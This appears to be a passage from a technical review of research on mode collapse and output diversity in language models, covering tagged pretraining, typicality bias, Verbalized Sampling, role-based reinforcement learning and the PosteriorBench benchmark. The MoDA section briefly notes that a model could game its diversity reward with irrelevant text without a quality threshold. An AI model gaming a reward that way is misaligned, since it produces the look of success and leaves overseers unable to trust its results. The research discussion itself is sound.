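CTRL, a 2019 language model by Keskar and colleagues, was trained on text labelled with control codes, which users could then include in a prompt to steer its output. In 2025, Gao and colleagues pretrained models on documents with metadata such as web addresses and model-written topics. If some training texts have no label, as in training for classifier-free guidance, the model also learns the unlabelled mixture. Otherwise, a prompt without a label is unfamiliar, and the output may not follow the mixture.

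Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, trained models to write the label themselves. In their version of the mixture formula, z is the content of an answer, such as its topic, setting and characters. Post-training should improve how the model writes about given content, p(y | x, z). But ordinary fine-tuning also pulls the choice of content, p(z | x), toward a narrow set of example answers. Their method tries to change only the writing:

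1. **Pretraining.** Another model writes short tags for each passage, such as "topic: family relationships" and "action: departure". The tags go before the passage, so the network learns to predict tags from the preceding text and the passage from its tags.
2. **Post-training.** Each example has a prompt, tags for the answer, and the answer. The network trains to predict the answer, but the loss leaves out nearly all the tags, so the examples don't directly teach it which content to choose.
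3. **Use.** The model writes tags after the user's prompt and then an answer that follows them. The researchers kept only the answer.

They compared this method with ordinary training at three sizes, using the same total number of pretraining tokens. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judge model described every story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as genre, location and main character. The table shows the average entropy of these words.

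| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Tags in training and in use | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Tags in training but not in use | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At the largest size, the tags recovered about 85% of the entropy that ordinary fine-tuning had removed, compared with 73% at the smallest size and 56% at the middle one. If the entropies are in bits, the gain at the largest size multiplies an attribute's effective support size by about 2.7.

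Without tags, the stories were about as uniform as after ordinary fine-tuning, so the training preserved variety in the choice of tags but not in untagged answers. Adding tags only in post-training also brought little benefit, but that test also included the tags in the loss, so the later introduction of tags may not be the only cause.

In another experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 200,000 stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The number of training topics still affected the models with tags, but much less. One possible reason for the remaining effect is that the same network produces both tags and answers, so training on answers can also shift the choice of tags.

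Average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning. At similar quality ratings, the stories with tags were more varied. The models are small, though, and their stories can be muddled. One introduces a woman called Amira and then gives the couple's names as Mir Hussein and Abbey. The size of the benefit depends on the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, diversity scores at a temperature of 1 were 8.1 with tags and 7.39 without.

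Writing the tags took about three days on eight H100 processors, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. Developers can reuse the tags for larger models, but they can't get the full benefit on an existing model without pretraining it again.

### Typicality bias in human preferences

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a cheaper remedy, based on a different explanation of collapse. They argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text, so the preference data used in post-training favours typical answers even when others are equally good. They write the reward as

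r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π₀(y) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the KL-regularised optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · r_true(y))

with β again the inverse of the penalty coefficient. Among equally useful answers, the bias works like a temperature of 1/(1 + αβ). Suppose two equally good jokes have probabilities of 60% and 40%. Without the bias, they keep these shares at any β. With α = 0.1, the more typical joke's share rises to 69% at β = 10 and 99% at β = 100.

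Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality.

These estimates can't be put directly into the formula, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the preference for typical text may be a preference for clearer answers.

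Preference data also cannot explain all of the collapse, because the Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning does not inherently reduce or increase variety. Outputs can start out too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and dataset, and fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target in either case.

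### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method in which the model gives several answers at once, usually five, and states a probability for each. The prompt can specify answers from the full distribution or only those with a stated probability below a threshold, such as 10%.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever it is asked. This is one particular joke if the prompt is "Tell me a joke about coffee", but a list resembling the distribution of jokes in pretraining if the prompt asks for jokes with probabilities. A reply can therefore contain varied jokes even if the model is still collapsed at the level of whole replies.

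In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting, recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and raised human ratings by 25.7%. Larger models benefited more, and lowering the probability threshold increased diversity further. The method needs no training or access to the model's internal probabilities, but it requires longer replies, and quality drops if the model has to write too many answers at once.

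It is less clear that the probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. The table shows the percentage of possible answers each model covered when it could give up to 100 answers.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, in the user's message | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| All answers with probabilities, in the user's message | 93.8 | 87.2 |
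| All answers, in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| Original Verbalized Sampling system prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Moving the request to the system prompt reduced coverage for both models, and stating probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons. These questions have short answers that a model can list, so the results don't contradict the gains in creative writing, but they suggest that much of the benefit can come from asking for a list. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, as West and Potts's models did when they wrote ten random numbers in one reply.

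Whether the stated probabilities are calibrated depends on what they should match. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states and compared the stated probabilities with how often each name appears in RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the probabilities averaged over ten replies had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the corpus frequencies, while direct prompting repeatedly produced states such as California and Texas. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that the comparison also covered countries and programming languages.

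This is evidence that the probabilities are calibrated to text frequencies when the set of possible answers is small and closed. An average over ten replies can be accurate even if the individual replies are not, and nobody can check a 5% probability attached to a joke in the same way. The probabilities can also be wrong about how often the model itself would give each answer. If California appears in 60% of direct replies but 12% of mentions in the corpus, no single probability can match both.

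*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared the probabilities that models stated for their actions with the frequencies of those actions in repeated samples, though it did not test Verbalized Sampling itself. The sampled frequencies were better calibrated for GPT-4.1-mini, while the stated probabilities were better calibrated for GPT-5.4-nano. Developers who need reliable proportions should therefore check them for the model they use.

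### Reinforcement learning with numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different answers under arbitrary labels. The method, MoDA, adds a label such as "You are role 1" or "You are role 2" to the system prompt, with up to six roles. The roles have no description, so the model has to learn what distinguishes them.

In each round of training, the model answers the same question once under every role. Each answer earns one reward for quality and another for its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets the distance reward only if its quality passes a threshold set by the original model's answers to that question. Without this condition, the model could earn the reward with irrelevant text. Further penalties discourage long answers, leaked role labels and switching between languages.

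On held-out open-ended questions, training Qwen3-8B this way raised the average embedding distance between answers from 0.13 to 0.48. The strongest competing training method reached 0.27. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. Adding role numbers to the untrained model helped much less. Training only for quality reduced diversity, and training only for diversity ruined accuracy when roles were used.

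The gain was small when the models had to propose a new scientific paper based on earlier ones. The distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and the quality score fell from 4.25 to 3.96. Embedding distance can also overstate variety. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight".

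Users who want one answer can leave out the role. Training changes the model's behaviour even without a role, although *Forty Shades of Blue* describes leaving it out as a return to the model's standard behaviour. Average accuracy without a role rose from 62.9% to 73.2% on seven tests after training. Two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, account for more than four-fifths of the increase. With reasoning switched on, accuracy rose by only one percentage point, so the training may mainly have fixed poor performance with reasoning off.

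A user also can't request a particular behaviour by role number, since nobody decided in advance what role 4 would be like. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models under named personas. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems lowered a model's score for staying in character from 3.19 to 3.06, while adding a randomly chosen persona to each training problem raised it to 3.41. Average accuracy on competition mathematics was about the same with both methods, but accuracy under the least helpful persona rose from 34% to 41%. Persona training therefore improved steerability, but these results don't show whether it makes responses to neutral prompts more varied.

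### Measuring how exactly a method conditions a model

Getting a model to show a behaviour is easier than reproducing how it would show that behaviour unprompted. A model told to swear may start with an insult, although the few swear words in its ordinary answers appear in otherwise normal explanations. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measured this difference. Their target is

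p(y | S) = p(y) / p(S) for outputs y that show behaviour S, and zero for all others

where p(S) is the total probability of the behaviour. This is Dymetman's filtered model with the behaviour in place of correctness, so discarding every other output gives exact samples. But if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 outputs, each example costs about 100,000 samples.

To get exact reference samples, Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 prompts. A program searched the responses for seven features, including em dashes, Chinese characters, profanity and mentions of goblins. They chose 21 combinations of prompt and feature as tasks, with the probability of the feature ranging from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. A method passes only if at least 10% of its outputs show the feature. The benchmark then compares those outputs with the target using KL divergence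 in both directions.

Here, forward KL measures how well a method covers the target, and reverse KL measures how realistic its outputs are. Suppose 90% of the outputs that swear are jokes and 10% are complaints. A method that produces only the jokes, in the right proportions, has a reverse KL of 0.11 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it never produces complaints. The benchmark limits each output's contribution to 50, which brings the forward KL down to 4.9. Now suppose half of a method's outputs match the target exactly and the other half are gibberish with a one-in-a-million probability under the target. Its forward KL is 0.69, but its reverse KL is 6.2.

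The methods differed greatly on a task where the prompt asks what "get sandbagged" means and the chosen behaviour is profanity. The table lists the number of inferences each method used, where one inference generates or scores one response.

| Method | Inferences | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true samples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| System prompt chosen from many candidates | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
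| Steering vector added to the internal state | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The fine-tuned model explained the phrase and swore in passing, much like the reference samples. The chosen prompt produced an insult with no explanation, and the steering vector produced mostly gibberish.

Across the 21 tasks, prompts and steering vectors barely improved after about 100,000 inferences. Fine-tuning overtook them only after about a million, because it first requires a search for enough examples. Five training methods from earlier work were meant to avoid this search by learning from the model's own outputs during training, but none was clearly better than fine-tuning with the same number of inferences. They often failed on the rarest behaviours, where those outputs contained almost no examples to learn from.

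Two simple changes helped. The first was to choose one of up to 16 good prompts at random for each response, which improved coverage without making outputs less realistic. Each prompt seems to reach a different part of the target, so mixing them across responses covers more of it. The second was to average a method's next-token probabilities with the original model's for the first part of a response, then optionally let the original model finish it. This improved both coverage and realism, probably because it weakens an excessive push toward the behaviour.

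Prompts and steering vectors also stayed far from the target in smaller tests on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. All methods scored worse on two behaviours that a judge model has to identify, including false claims of having a body. Responses in those tests could be up to 2,048 tokens long, rather than 50, and KL divergence adds up over tokens, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

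A method with a high KL divergence can still be useful. Someone who asks for a reply in Chinese wants a good one, even if it differs from what the model writes when it slips into Chinese by accident. Exact conditioning matters more to researchers who study how a rare failure happens or estimate how often it does. Even with the best fine-tuned models, the estimated probability of a behaviour was off by a factor of about four on average, and with the best prompts it was off by a factor of 20 to 90.

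### Variety between answers and blends within them

Most of these experiments measured variety and not blending:

| Method | Variety between answers | Blends within an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tags before the answer | Largely restored in stories | No separate measure |
| Verbalized Sampling | Increased within a list of answers | Only overall quality |
| Numbered roles | Increased across roles on most tasks | A penalty for mixed languages |
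| Named personas in training | Not the aim | Scores for staying in character |
| Prompts and steering in PosteriorBench | Poor coverage of the target | Counted only as part of reverse KL |
| Fine-tuning on true samples | Better coverage, at high cost | Counted only as part of reverse KL |

In theory, choosing a pattern before writing should prevent blends caused by uncertainty about which pattern to follow. Once a tag specifies "Baghdad", the model no longer needs to divide probability between cities. But the model can follow a tag imperfectly, and tags can conflict. Springer and colleagues measured the variety of the stories but not how faithfully each story followed its tags.

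Numbered roles provide the clearest evidence that training for variety can cause blends. In some runs without the penalty for mixed languages, the model switched languages within an answer, which increased the measured distance but lowered quality. Embedding distance can't distinguish a new idea from an unusual combination of old ones, so a method that rewards this distance needs a separate check for blends.

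PosteriorBench could detect both problems, because a missing pattern raises forward KL and an improbable hybrid raises reverse KL. But gibberish also raises reverse KL, so reverse KL alone can't be used to count blends. A direct test could ask models trained on known answer formats, such as those in *Echo Chamber*, for one format. A program could then count the answers that also contain features of another format.
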